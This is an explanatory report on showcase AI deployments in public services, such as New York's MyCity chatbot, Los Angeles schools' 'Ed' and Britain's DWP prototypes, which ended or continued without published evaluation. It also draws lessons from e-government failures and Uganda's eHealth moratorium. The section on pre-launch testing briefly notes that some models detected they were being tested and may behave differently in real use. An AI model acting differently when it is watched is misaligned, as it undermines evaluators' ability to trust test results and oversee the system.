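# Why publicised AI deployments disappear without evaluation, and how monitoring after launch could prevent it

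## Showcase deployments, evaluation and monitoring

Governments, charities and companies increasingly offer AI services directly to the public. Chatbots advise pregnant women and farmers, tutoring software comments on pupils' essays, and algorithms sort applications for social assistance. Many of these services launch with considerable publicity. Some later disappear, and nobody outside the organisation learns how many people used them or whether they helped. Others keep running with the same questions unanswered. Post-deployment monitoring, which is any measurement of a system and its effects after real people have begun to use it, could answer these questions.

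A showcase deployment is an AI service that an organisation releases to real users and publicises as a success, or as a model for others, at or near launch and before anyone knows its results. One example is New York City's MyCity chatbot, which answered questions about city government. Officials under Mayor Eric Adams predicted that people would "come and watch what we're doing in New York City" (The Markup, *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot*, 2026). Journalists at The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot in 2024 and found it telling businesses to break the law.

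Publicity is less of a problem when it follows a good result. The Brazilian state of Espírito Santo tried out Letrus, a program that gives pupils feedback on their essays, alongside a randomised study. Pupils with Letrus wrote more essays and scored higher on national writing tests. The state expanded the program to all its schools only after these results. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, describes the case in *An AI Evaluation Framework for the Development Sector*.

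Espírito Santo first ran a pilot, a time-limited trial of a service with real users, meant to inform a decision on wider use. Amsterdam's welfare department ran one from April to July 2023 with an algorithm called Smart Check, which marked applications for social assistance as worth investigating or not. In its entry for the algorithm, the city committed to deciding at the end of the pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents. A pilot can also be a showcase if the organiser declares it a success before making that decision.

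### Who is involved

The deployer is the body that offers the service to people, such as a ministry, a school district or a charity. The supplier is the company that builds or runs the system for the deployer. The funder pays, and may be a foundation, an aid agency or the deployer itself.

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the page of definitions in the EU's AI Act, uses "deployer" in much the same sense. Its nearest term for a supplier is "provider", which also covers a public authority that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A health ministry with an own-brand chatbot could therefore be both deployer and provider, even if a contractor wrote all the code.

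In real cases, the roles overlap further. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes for possible errors during a patient's visit. Penda built the tool with the firm behind its electronic medical records, on top of a model from OpenAI, so it is partly the supplier as well as the deployer. The Gates Foundation funded the randomised trial of the tool, and the health organisation PATH sponsored the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

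Users are vulnerable if they depend on a service, cannot easily go elsewhere, or cannot easily complain. A person claiming benefits cannot apply to a different welfare office, and a pupil gets whatever tutor the school has chosen. The AI Act uses similar criteria. Before adding a use of AI to the Act's high-risk category, the European Commission must consider, among other things, whether people can reasonably opt out of the outcome and whether their status, knowledge, circumstances or age puts them in a weak position relative to the deployer (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 7*). Vulnerability also makes usage figures less informative. A company can see the loss when shoppers who dislike its chatbot leave, but a claimant who gets bad advice may have to stay, so heavy use of a welfare service is weak evidence that it works.

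### Four levels of evaluation

Engineers and economists both talk about "evaluation" and mean different things by it. To an engineer it is usually a test of the AI model. To an economist it is a study of incomes, exam results or illness. The Center for Global Development convened 30 experts in December 2025 to agree on a common vocabulary, a process that the Center for Global Development's *The London Convening* describes. The outcome, the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), came out in April 2026 and separates four questions. An AI helpline for pregnant women can illustrate each of them:

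1. Model evaluation: does the system work as intended? The helpline can tell a medical question from small talk, and its medical answers are accurate.
2. Product evaluation: do people use it? Women message the helpline once, and some still message it a month later.
3. User evaluation: does it change what they think, know or do? Women who use the helpline recognise a danger sign and go to a clinic.
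4. Impact evaluation: does it improve their lives? Fewer of them fall seriously ill than among similar women without the helpline.

Product evaluation has two standard measures. Activation is the share of people offered a service who use it at least once, and retention is the share of those users still using it after a stated time.

FarmerChat, which gives farming advice to around 1.6 million smallholders in six countries, has figures for three of the four questions. On one crop benchmark, extra training raised the model's average recall, roughly the share of correct material that its answers included, from 0.26 to above 0.5. Removing a long registration form improved sign-up completion by 21 percent. In a Kenyan survey, about seven in ten users said the advice had led them to take some practical action on the farm. It is not yet known whether users harvest or earn more, and Digital Green,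 which built FarmerChat, is running randomised trials to find out. These figures come from the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*. One of its two authors is Digital Green's chief executive, so the figures are the deployer's own account. The paper acknowledges that users' reports of their own behaviour are "no substitute" for a trial.

An average can also hide a group that the service fails. The experts at the London meeting wanted deployers to check for harm to women and vulnerable people at all four levels. Women make up 35 percent of FarmerChat's users, and interviews pointed to low trust as the reason more of them stay away.

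People disagree about when to measure impact. The Center's 2025 framework advised funders not to ask for impact evaluations before the product works and people use it. *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI*, by IDinsight, a research organisation that helped publish the playbook, recommends a more circular process of checking that the model and product function, measuring impact early to get a baseline, improving the service through quick experiments, and measuring impact again once enough has changed. Waiting avoids wasting money on a trial of a broken product. But many deployments are short, and one that leaves measuring impact until last may close before anyone does it.

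### Before launch and after it

Evaluation before launch mostly checks whether the system works as intended. A team writes sample questions, compares the system's answers with good ones, and tries to provoke it into dangerous output. These tests are worth doing, but they miss a lot. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give several reasons: the same input can produce different outputs, real users behave in ways that test-writers did not foresee, and some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

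Monitoring after launch picks up from there. Rao and colleagues count any measurement as monitoring, continuous or not, from the moment a system is in at least partial working operation. They restrict themselves to the system and whatever interacts with it directly, and sort the work into six kinds:

- whether the system still functions as intended
- whether the service stays up
- how people and the system interact
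- security
- compliance with rules
- large-scale effects on people

Most of this helps a deployer find out whether something has gone wrong. The EU's legal term, "post-market monitoring", similarly refers to what providers do to spot a need for corrective or preventive action. Benefit gets less attention, and NIST's staff list the lack of metrics for beneficial impacts on humans among the gaps in the field.

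An impact evaluation compares outcomes between people offered a service and similar people who were not. It takes place after launch, so it is part of monitoring in the broad sense, but it differs from other monitoring in having a comparison group. Suppose the helpline's records show that nearly all its regular users attend their check-ups. The helpline may have persuaded them, or the women who keep using it may be the ones who would have gone anyway. More data about users alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Deployers also need to plan the comparison before launch, because offering the service to everybody on the first day leaves no comparison group.

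### When good scores do not carry over

AI Consult is one of the few tools with published results for all four questions, and they differ from one question to the next. Penda's own staff rated 100 randomly chosen cases from the first version in 2024. They gave 85 cases four or five points out of five and found none unsafe. But clinicians had to press a button to get the advice, and they did so in only about 60 percent of visits. So Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background of every visit and interrupt only when it detected a serious problem.

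*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the new version of the tool. Independent physicians who read the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors where clinicians had it. *Time* magazine covered the study, which felt like a turning point to people in global development, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. But in follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

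*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, then reported a randomised trial in which 103 clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics worked with or without AI Consult. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of those cases and disregarded it in 232. Those with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of their patients, compared with 2.0 percent in the other group.

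The trial does not show that AI Consult is useless. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, with a range from 45 percent lower odds of treatment failure to 8 percent higher. Few primary care patients get seriously worse whatever the clinician does, so a trial of about 9,000 people could easily miss a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Still, a reader who saw only the 16 percent figure would have expected a much larger benefit to patients than the trial detected.

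### Five ways a deployment can go

Ending a bad system is a success. The failure that matters here is ending or continuing a system without learning from it. Deployments can go five ways, and learning is more likely in some than in others.

In a planned end, the deployer closes the service on a date or after a test that it set in advance. Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check comes close. The city shelved the project in late 2024, after five years and hundreds of thousands of euros. It did so partly because the system was biased and no better than the human case workers, and partly because of political pressure. Outsiders can find out what went wrong because the city gave reporters its code and documents, ran their tests on the real data and gave them the aggregate results, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts.

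Abandonment, whether by decision or inaction, ends the building or use of a system, and it can be right or wrong. It is quiet when the deployer does not announce or explain it. *The Independent* reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had dropped at least six AI prototypes, including two it had recently presented as examples of what AI could do for its staff. *The Guardian* uncovered this through freedom of information requests. According to *Tech Monitor*, the projects had run into problems with scaling, reliability and testing, which may well have been good reasons to stop.

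A service can also end through supplier collapse, when the company behind it fails or withdraws and the deployer cannot continue alone. The risk depends partly on early design choices. Penda can replace the model in AI Consult with another company's, but a charity that rents a finished chatbot without having the code or the records may be unable to keep the service running.

A political cancellation follows a change of leadership or political mood, and may not be based on the service's results. Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams as mayor of New York, cited the cost of the MyCity chatbot, which he put at around half a million dollars. StateScoop put the cost of building its foundations alone at nearly $600,000. By 4 February 2026 the city had taken the chatbot down and posted a notice saying its "beta test has ended" and directing users to the city's main website.

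The remaining possibility is that the service continues for years unexamined. New York's chatbot was an example before it became a political issue, though only a partial one because journalists had tested it. In April 2024 the city kept it online after those tests, as The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) documented, and Adams argued that it needed real-world experience to improve. The city added disclaimers and corrected some answers, and the chatbot ran for another 22 months. Clearer examples are hard to name because a service that nobody has examined leaves little to cite.

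## How e-government projects and mobile health pilots failed

Researchers encountered unexamined services long before public chatbots existed. In the 1990s, governments in poorer countries were computerising customs offices, personnel records and land licensing, often with aid money. Health services on mobile phones followed. The government projects are known as e-government, a term for any use of information technology in the public sector's work. Few of these projects had published results, but researchers estimated how many had failed, and people still cite their figures.

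### Heeks's estimate

The most quoted numbers come from Richard Heeks, who studies information technology in developing countries at the University of Manchester. Heeks (2003), in *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail*, argued that the majority of such projects fail at least in part. The book chapter *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) reproduces his breakdown:

- Total failures, 35 percent. The organisation never puts the system into operation, or drops it straight after doing so.
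- Partial failures, 50 percent. The project misses major goals, or has significant unwanted results, or both.
- Successes, 15 percent. Most of the groups with a stake in the project reach their major goals without significant unwanted results.

*eGovernment in Africa* (Heeks, 2003) gives cases of each class. A municipal government in Southern Africa introduced an information system for land licensing. It was a total failure because nobody ever used it, largely because it threatened powerful groups who made money from licences. In Mauritius, several hundred large firms began reporting and paying their taxes through a single electronic channel. The project counts as a success because errors and payment arrears fell.

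The partial failures are more varied. South Africa's central government put touch-screen kiosks in remote communities in the North-West Province. People liked them at first, but the content was neither local nor up to date, people stopped using them, and the kiosks were gone in under a year. Heeks calls this a sustainability failure, meaning that a project works at first and ends after a year or so. Ghana's Volta River Authority computerised its accounts and personnel records. Most managers in the finance department welcomed the change, while some lower-level staff resented it and many older workers avoided the system. Heeks calls this a zero-sum failure, in which one group gains and another loses.

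On this estimate, half of all projects fall into a category that ranges from a system most managers liked to one that missed every major goal. Later writers often add the 35 and 50 percent and report that 85 percent of e-government projects fail. The sum is correct, but it groups the Ghanaian accounts system with the land-licensing system that nobody used.

A project's classification also depends on when someone evaluates it. According to the University of Manchester's *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales*, the £12.4 billion IT programme of Britain's National Health Service was a partial failure at the time of writing, but might count as a success three, five or ten years later. An evaluator who visited the South African kiosks in their first months would have recorded a success, but the kiosks later failed.

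### How thin the basis was

In his survey of Africa, Heeks named the lack of evidence as the greatest barrier to any estimate, and remarked that even aid donors "rarely seem to produce reports". He had a World Bank study in which almost all the public-sector projects were partial failures, a study of personnel systems in three African governments, all of which missed their stated objectives, and a few others. Of the 11 e-government projects he counted himself, two were total failures and nine were partial failures.

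Eleven projects are too few to estimate a percentage reliably. If 15 percent of African projects succeeded, a random sample of 11 would still contain no successes about one time in six (0.85^11 ≈ 0.17). Even with a true success rate of 24 percent, this would happen about one time in 20. The sample is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because researchers do not usually pick case studies at random. The count also does not closely match the famous breakdown, since 2 of the 11 projects (18 percent) were total failures, roughly half the 35 percent estimated for developing countries as a whole.

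An earlier version of the figure had even less evidence behind it. Heeks (1998), in *Information Technology, Government and Development*, reported on a workshop where he had offered a "guesstimate" that up to 80 percent of public-sector IT applications could count as failures. The abstract of his talk, printed in the same document, says "quite possibly at least 80%", which makes the number a minimum instead of a maximum.

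Tiago Peixoto, a political scientist at the World Bank, cites the bank's *Digital Dividends* report for a success rate below 20 percent. This is close to Heeks's 15 percent, but it confirms his estimate only if it comes from a separate count of projects.

It is hard to guess whether the failure rate is overstated, because conspicuous failures attract researchers, or understated, because quietly abandoned projects leave nothing to study. Evidence for success can be weak too. *eGovernment in Africa* lists South Africa's 1999 voter registration system, which registered 18.4 million people in nine days, among its successes, but the account comes from Microsoft, a technology supplier.

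Heeks concluded that all the evidence pointed to high rates of failure. This seems fair, since most of the projects that anyone studied fell short of a major goal. But the percentages are too uncertain to serve as a baseline for claiming that AI deployments fail more or less often than e-government projects did.

### What later reviews add

Research since then has added more about the causes of failure than about failure rates. In *E-Government Information Systems (IS) Project Failure in Developing Countries*, Nyansiro, Mtebe and Kissaka (2021) selected 64 of the 86 studies they found in academic libraries. They identified 18 broad causes of failure and broke these down into 181 root causes. Poor requirements engineering, meaning failures in finding out and writing down what a system must do, had the most root causes, with 22. Poor project management had 19, and missing or incomplete features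 had 16.

The 22 root causes are different ways of getting requirements wrong that the literature mentions, so their number does not show that bad requirements caused more project failures than anything else. Seven of the eight search phrases were about failure, barriers, challenges or issues, and only one was about success. The review therefore cannot show how often the same faults occur in successful projects, and a fault equally common in successful and failed projects does not explain the failures.

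The review's cases are more useful. Tanzania launched a national web portal called Mwananchi in 2009 as the main gateway between citizens and government, revamped it in 2014, and later abandoned it. Thailand launched a smart card in 2003, produced cards that did not work electronically, and gave up the project in 2006. Tanzania's National Health Insurance Fund accepted a claims-processing system that lacked critical features, so staff had to move data between its parts by hand. The system was slow and prone to errors, and the fund had to start another project to repair it. This last case comes from a report by Tanzania's National Audit Office, which shows that a public auditor can record faults that a deployer has little reason to publicise.

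Heeks, Mundy and Salazar (1999) similarly judged, in *Why Health Care Information Systems Succeed or Fail*, that most health care information systems were likely to fail in some way. The journal article *Health information systems* calls the evidence on success and failure rates weak but still treats failure as an important problem.

### The design–reality gap

Every design contains assumptions about the place where people will use it, such as what equipment they have, how they make decisions and what they want. In *Causes of E-Government Success and Failure*, Heeks (2003) argued that the more these assumptions differ from the actual situation, the greater the risk of failure. He called this difference the design–reality gap.

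An assessor examines seven dimensions, known by the acronym ITPOSMO: the information people use, the technology, the work processes, people's objectives and values, the number and skills of the staff, how management is organised, and other resources, mainly time and money. For each one, the assessor describes the current situation and what the design requires, then scores the gap between them from 0 (no gap) to 10 (complete mismatch). The seven scores add up to a total between 0 and 70.

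Arief, Wahab and Sensuse (2021), in *Model ITPOSMO untuk Evaluasi E-Government*, give the bands for interpreting the total, worded for a project that is already running:

- 0 to 14: the project has largely succeeded and will probably continue to.
- 15 to 28: it is probably only a partial success.
- 29 to 42: it is probably a partial failure.
- 43 to 56: it is failing.
- 57 to 70: it is a total failure and will remain one without significant action.

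In the four bands above 14, the outlook holds unless somebody closes the gaps.

The worked example below is a system designed to support an East African fisheries ministry's strategic decisions with scientific information. Heeks describes gaps on four of the seven dimensions but gives no scores, so the scores here are invented for illustration, with low ones where he mentions no gap.

| Dimension | What the design assumed | What the ministry was like | Score |
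|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Officials value formal strategic information | They relied on informal information and gut feeling | 8 |
| Technology | No gap mentioned | No gap mentioned | 2 |
| Processes | Officials make decisions in a structured, rational way | Decisions were personal and sometimes political | 8 |
| Objectives and values | People respect rules and logic | Self-interest and hidden agendas counted for more | 9 |
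| Staffing and skills | No gap mentioned | No gap mentioned | 3 |
| Management systems and structures | The ministry has structures for strategic decisions | It had none | 9 |
| Other resources | No gap mentioned | No gap mentioned | 2 |
| Total | | | 41 |

A total of 41 suggests partial failure. In practice, the system worked in that it produced information, but the decision makers ignored it.

Designers can also use the scores to help decide where to intervene. Suppose they replaced the formal reports with short briefings that suited the way officials already worked, and this cut the information score from 8 to 4 and the process score from 8 to 5. The total would fall to 34 but stay in the same band. To get below 29, the designers would need to deal with the ministry's politics or its missing structures, which better software would not fix.

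A system that matched its surroundings perfectly would change nothing, and governments buy these systems to change something, so the aim is not to reduce the total to zero. Heeks describes a trade-off in which more ambitious projects promise larger benefits and run larger risks. The World Bank study similarly found that the ambitious or complex projects were the most likely to fail. Johannesburg's metropolitan council kept its ambitions modest when it built an internal website. It relied mainly on technology it already owned, gave users the information they wanted, and set the project up cheaply and in small steps. The project succeeded, and the council extended it to community leaders.

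### Where the gaps come from

Heeks thought large gaps were most likely when the designers were far from the users, physically or psychologically. He described three typical forms. Designers may plan for machinery and logic when the office's work depends on people and politics. They may take a system built for private companies and use it in a public body. Or they may bring a design from one country to another, which he saw as the main problem in Africa, where donors, consultants and technology vendors introduced Western systems.

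Ghana's customs service automated its data with a system from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body in Geneva. The system assumed a culture of compliance that did not exist in the same form in Ghana. Only a "tiny minority" of departments used it, and tax evasion and fraud continued.

A system that saves money in Europe can lose money in Africa. Heeks reports that average public-sector wage costs in Africa could be a tenth of Western ones or less, while computing cost two to three times as much. For example, a system that cost $100,000 in Europe and replaced $150,000 of clerical wages would save $50,000. In an African ministry, the same system might cost $200,000 and replace $15,000 of wages, losing $185,000 even though it worked equally well.

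AI services can have such gaps even when they are built and used in the same country. Penda Health built the first version of AI Consult for its own clinics and wrongly assumed that clinicians would routinely press a button for advice. It was close enough to the clinicians to notice the mistake.

### Limits of the model

Adding up seven equally weighted scores can hide a fatal problem. For example, powerful groups blocked the land-licensing system. If the technology, staff, budget and everything else had fitted perfectly, and only objectives and values had scored 10, the total would have been 10, well inside the band for success. Yet nobody would have used the system. Heeks calls objectives and values the key dimension, but the sum gives it no extra weight. An assessor would do better to look at the largest single gap as well as the total.

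The bands are also more precise than the judgements behind them. In the fisheries example, scoring technology 4 instead of 2 would raise the total to 43 and change the verdict from partial failure to failure.

A project's score can depend on who does the scoring. Arief and colleagues applied the model to an online service that sells data and publications for Indonesia's statistics agency. They interviewed the development team and the managers responsible, and found the service probably only partly successful. They scored how well the agency had implemented each factor instead of the gap, and reversed the rating bands to match. Developers and managers know their system well, but they have reasons to score it generously, and the agency's customers might have given different scores. The study questions for Heeks's *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* raise the same difficulty by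 asking whether a project has just one design and one reality. At the Volta River Authority, for example, a manager and an older clerk would have described the same office quite differently.

Some failures do not fit the gap model. In *The Origins of Failure*, Masiero examined well-implemented systems that seemed to match users' view of reality but still disappointed their main stakeholders, using a ration-card system in the Indian state of Kerala as her case. She kept the idea of the gap and looked for its root causes. *Assessment of e-government projects*, a study of large Indian systems, also finds gap analysis useful but inadequate for such complex projects, and adds an analysis of the groups that supply a system and those that demand it.

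Most importantly, the model is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them. Heeks derived the seven dimensions from cases of success and failure, and tested the model on six case studies from South Asia, Southern Africa, Central Asia and the Middle East. Six cases are too few to show that projects scoring 50 fail more often than projects scoring 30. Showing that would require scoring many projects before launch and following them afterwards, and donors and governments mostly did not keep such records. The list of dimensions is still worth using before a launch to find wrong assumptions while they are easy to fix, but the total score is best treated as a prompt for discussion.

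### Uganda's halt on new health pilots

Heeks and his successors studied projects one by one. In Uganda around 2010, the number of projects itself became a problem. The government committed little money to health and the mobile phone network was growing fast, so outsiders and local inventors started mobile health projects.

James Zere, writing for the Ugandan health-rights group CEHURD, lists some of the resulting projects. UNICEF ran several. The Uganda Health Information Network passed information between community health workers and higher levels of the health system. Students at Makerere University produced WinSenga, a smartphone app for checking on babies in the womb, in 2011 and Matibabu, an app to test for malaria without a needle, in 2012. The National Drug Authority let people check whether a medicine was genuine by texting in a code from the packet.

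Any one of these might have been worthwhile, but together they led to complaints of "pilotitis", in which a country accumulates pilots that neither grow into lasting services nor end in a clear decision. UNICEF drew what Zere calls a "pilotitis map" of the country's projects. Heeks had already described part of the problem in 1998 as replication failure, in which a successful pilot cannot be reproduced on a larger scale. Pilotitis is broader because it also includes pilots that nobody seriously tried to expand and whose results nobody used.

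In a letter dated January 2012 (reference ADM 45/273/01), the Ministry of Health halted new eHealth projects until it had comprehensive guidelines. The halt was not quite a ban, because it was subject to administrative approval measures.

*A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda's eHealth environment* (Mukooyo, Lutwama and colleagues, 2015) sets out the ministry's reasons. Pilots had been "mushrooming" without coordination, and the ministry wanted stronger oversight and regulation so that public and donor money would benefit the population most. This is close to an official account, since two of the paper's five authors worked at the ministry and another at UNICEF Uganda.

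Support also came from outside government. Zere called the moratorium a timely intervention in a fast-growing and largely unregulated sector that could affect many people. His main concern was that legal responsibility for patients' data had to be settled before the projects could become real services.

One of the main conditions for lifting the moratorium was an eHealth policy that everyone involved could accept. In January 2015, three years after the letter, the ministry was still collecting views on what Mukooyo and colleagues call "draft 0" of a framework. The organisers invited 359 people to a workshop in Kampala, and 163 came. Each wrote their top priority on a card and pinned it under one of seven headings from a World Health Organization toolkit.

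The 132 cards show what people in the field thought was missing. Information services and applications had 36 cards, mostly on managing and using data. Technical standards had 31, and about half of these were requests for systems that could exchange information. Leadership and governance had 22, mostly on who should approve access to health data. Strategic planning had 21 and infrastructure 14. Only two cards were about financial management, and the other six were classed as "others". None of the largest groups was about proof that a project had improved anyone's health. Uganda later adopted a national eHealth policy and a strategy for 2017 to 2021.

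A moratorium also stops useful projects, and it is probably hardest on small teams. UNICEF had staff in Kampala and worked closely with the ministry, but a group of students with a promising malaria test would have found an approval process much harder to navigate. A moratorium also protects existing pilots, however poor, because they face no new competition or scrutiny.

Defenders of the halt might reply that projects could still seek approval, and that a pilot that leads nowhere also takes money away from patients. Mukooyo and colleagues emphasised the second point, the best use of public and donor funds. Zere made the legal argument that pilots needed rules on matters such as data protection to become lasting services. These arguments are reasonable for a short halt but weaker for one still in force after three years, because the harm from delaying good projects grows each year, while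 better rules bring no benefit until somebody finishes writing them.

The evidence does not show whether the halt mostly stopped duplicates or mostly stopped newcomers, because neither Zere nor Mukooyo and colleagues report how many projects the ministry approved, how many it refused, or how many teams gave up. The letter controlled which projects could begin. As both accounts describe it, it did not require projects already under way to publish results or set a date for a decision, so learning from them would have required a different rule.

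### Failure patterns to test against AI deployments

Several patterns recur in the e-government cases and the Ugandan pilots, and each is specific enough to look for in an AI service:

- **Use fades or never starts.** People try the service at launch and stop, as with the South African kiosks, or ignore it from the beginning.
- **The sponsor moves on.** The service works for as long as a donor, consultant or senior champion looks after it, and then stops.
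- **The design does not fit the place.** The builders assume equipment, working habits or motives that the users do not have.
- **The deployer accepts an unfinished system.** Staff then make up for the missing parts by hand, as at Tanzania's health insurance fund.
- **One group gains and another loses.** A single verdict of success or failure conceals the difference.
- **Nobody has to decide.** Pilots continue or lapse because no date or test forces a choice between expanding and ending them.
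- **Nobody publishes the result.** The next team starts without knowing what the last one learned.

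## Publicised AI deployments that ended without a published evaluation

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, New York's city government and schools in Los Angeles all presented AI tools as examples of what the technology could do for the public, then dropped them without publishing their own evaluations. Reporters and auditors investigated these cases, so there is more evidence about them than usual, but they cannot show how common such endings are.

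### Los Angeles: the chatbot "Ed"

On 20 March 2024, the Los Angeles Unified School District launched a chatbot called Ed in a school gym, with a DJ and a person dressed as Ed's sun mascot. "We know it will succeed," said the district's superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, according to The Markup's *California's Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI deals*. Ed would use the district's data to tell each pupil where they were falling behind and direct them to suitable work. It would also remind pupils about assignments and tell families about bus schedules and cafeteria menus.

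The supplier was AllHere, a Boston startup whose earlier chatbot answered parents' routine questions about school. Its July 2023 contract with the district was worth about $6 million over five years. The district had paid about $3 million of this when the chatbot shut down. According to Education Week (2026), this was for services AllHere had provided.

A district spokesperson refused to tell The Markup how many pupils and parents had used Ed or how well it had performed. The number of users matters for judging the spending, because $3 million would come to $1,500 each for 2,000 users and $15 each for 200,000. Press accounts differ on how widely the district deployed Ed. *LA Unified faces criticism after collapse of splashy AI tool "Ed"* (Chapman, 2024) described the district as the first in the country to deploy AI for families at scale, but *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent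 Amid Federal Investigation* (Blume, 2026) reported that the district unplugged Ed before deploying it widely.

The evidence on Ed's quality is anecdotal. Pupils who tried it at the launch got "rather boilerplate but potentially helpful answers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students*. A district official told the newspaper that Ed answered only questions it recognised, and might otherwise reply "Ask your teacher". Dan Chang, a maths teacher with a son in the district, told Chapman that Ed mostly gave general information that parents could find elsewhere on the district's website. He was running for the school board, so he had a reason to be critical.

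The district said in a statement that it had "achieved its goal of developing a product" that gave pupils individualised learning pathways. A deployer can meet that goal on launch day, whether or not pupils learn more from it.

The Ed chatbot lasted 86 days. On 14 June 2024, AllHere told the district that it had furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched the chatbot off because it had relied on AllHere's employees to supervise it. The wider web platform, also called Ed, stayed online. Officials said they had seen no sign of trouble before that day. They hoped to bring the chatbot back but would not say when.

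AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. Two months later, federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors of nearly $10 million. She pleaded not guilty, and by April 2025 she was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case, according to Law360's *USA v. Smith-Griffin*. The charges concern what she told investors about the company's revenue, not whether Ed worked.

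The public learned of AllHere's troubles from The 74, an education news site, which also published a former employee's allegations about the handling of pupils' data. Carvalho promised a task force to find out what had gone wrong. Seshadri and Márquez Rosales (2026), in *LAUSD School Board Delays Decision on Superintendent Carvalho After FBI Raids*, date this promise to July 2024 and found no public account of the task force's progress or results. Education Week places the promise after Smith-Griffin's indictment, but also found no announcements since.

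In February 2026, as part of a criminal investigation, FBI agents searched Carvalho's home and office, and the Florida home of Debra Kerr, a sales consultant who had helped AllHere win the contract. The school board put Carvalho on paid leave. He resigned on 21 June 2026, writing in his resignation letter that schools should be able to focus on pupils "without distraction".

It is not clear what the FBI is investigating. Blume's law enforcement sources said the inquiry at least partly concerned Carvalho's dealings with a subcontractor that had brought the chatbot project to the district. Federal authorities have not publicly connected the inquiry to AllHere, and a court sealed the documents supporting the search warrants. Prosecutors had not charged Carvalho or Kerr when Carvalho resigned, and he denies any wrongdoing.

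Letters the district released in August 2026 show that the board had been planning to vote on firing Carvalho. LAist's *Newly-released letters show L.A. school board moved to fire Alberto Carvalho* (2026) describes more than a dozen alleged violations of policy and, in some cases, state law, many involving gifts and income he had not disclosed. The board alleged that he accepted $4,633.37 in travel and lodging from AllHere to speak at a conference, and attended dinners during the procurement process. His lawyers called the board's letter a "political hit job" and said the district's earlier inquiries into AllHere had cleared him.

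None of these allegations concerns whether Ed helped pupils. Two years after the shutdown, the number of families who had used the chatbot was not public, although the exact alleged cost of Carvalho's trip was.

### Britain: the welfare department's prototypes

In November 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and runs Britain's jobcentres, highlighted three tools as examples of how AI could support its staff. Aigent summarised evidence for decision letters, to speed up personal independence payments, a benefit for people with long-term illnesses or disabilities. A-cubed gave jobcentre staff quick access to guidance when they advised claimants. Whitemail scanned incoming letters for signs that the writer was vulnerable.

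By late January 2025, the department had dropped Aigent, A-cubed and at least four other prototypes, while Whitemail remained in use. *AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, 2025) lists staff training and better communication systems among the purposes of the dropped tools, but gives no costs.

Like *The Guardian*, Anna Dent made freedom of information requests about the trials. *DWP AI*, which describes her findings, reports that the department tried A-cubed at a few test sites to see whether it was feasible. The original plan was for the tool to draw on letters between the department and claimants as well as official guidance. The trial version left the letters out, and the department told staff not to enter personal information but did not explain the change. Dent found out even less about Aigent, mainly that the developers had trained it on redacted health data.

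None of this shows how well the tools worked. *Tech Monitor* reported types of problems, such as reliability, but not measured results. A tool that got one in five answers wrong and one that got one in 500 wrong could both have "reliability problems".

The department told Dent that it was using lessons from A-cubed to build a new tool, DWP Ask. A government spokesperson told Toth that such projects are "deliberately short" and that the government does not expect all of them to last.

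Britain also has a public register of algorithmic tools, which the government made mandatory for its departments in February 2024. It covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect people. The DWP published its first entry on 10 February 2025, a year after the mandate and two weeks after the news about the dropped prototypes.

Two days after that news, a member of the public asked for a list of the tools the department planned to register. The department refused because it would publish the information eventually. It also argued that early disclosure could mislead people and that it should choose when to publish, according to the *Decision notice* (2025) from the ICO, the regulator that enforces freedom of information law. In September 2025, the ICO ordered the department to release the names within 30 days. Some of the tools were already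 in use, and the department had set no date for publishing the rest of its entries.

Even a complete register would probably have left out A-cubed and Aigent, because the department did not plan to publish entries for tools that had not passed the concept stage. The department could therefore promote a prototype in November and drop it by January without breaking the register's rules as it understood them.

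### New York: the MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The chatbot was part of MyCity, a website that Mayor Eric Adams had announced as a "one-stop shop" for city services. In March 2025, the city extended it to general questions about city government.

The city had spent more than $100 million on the whole MyCity website by October 2025. The chatbot's foundations cost nearly $600,000, less than 1 percent of that amount.

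Outsiders measured more in this case than in the other two. In 2024, reporters found the chatbot telling landlords they could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, and businesses they could refuse cash. Both are illegal in New York. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

The city's elected comptroller, who audits its agencies, then examined the whole website and published the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) on 30 December 2025, more than two years after the chatbot's launch. When the auditors asked whether a restaurant could leave its trash five feet from its property line, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It gave no useful answer to a slightly ungrammatical question about summer camps for a five-year-old, but gave one to a tidier version.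 The auditors worried that this sensitivity to wording would disadvantage people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language.

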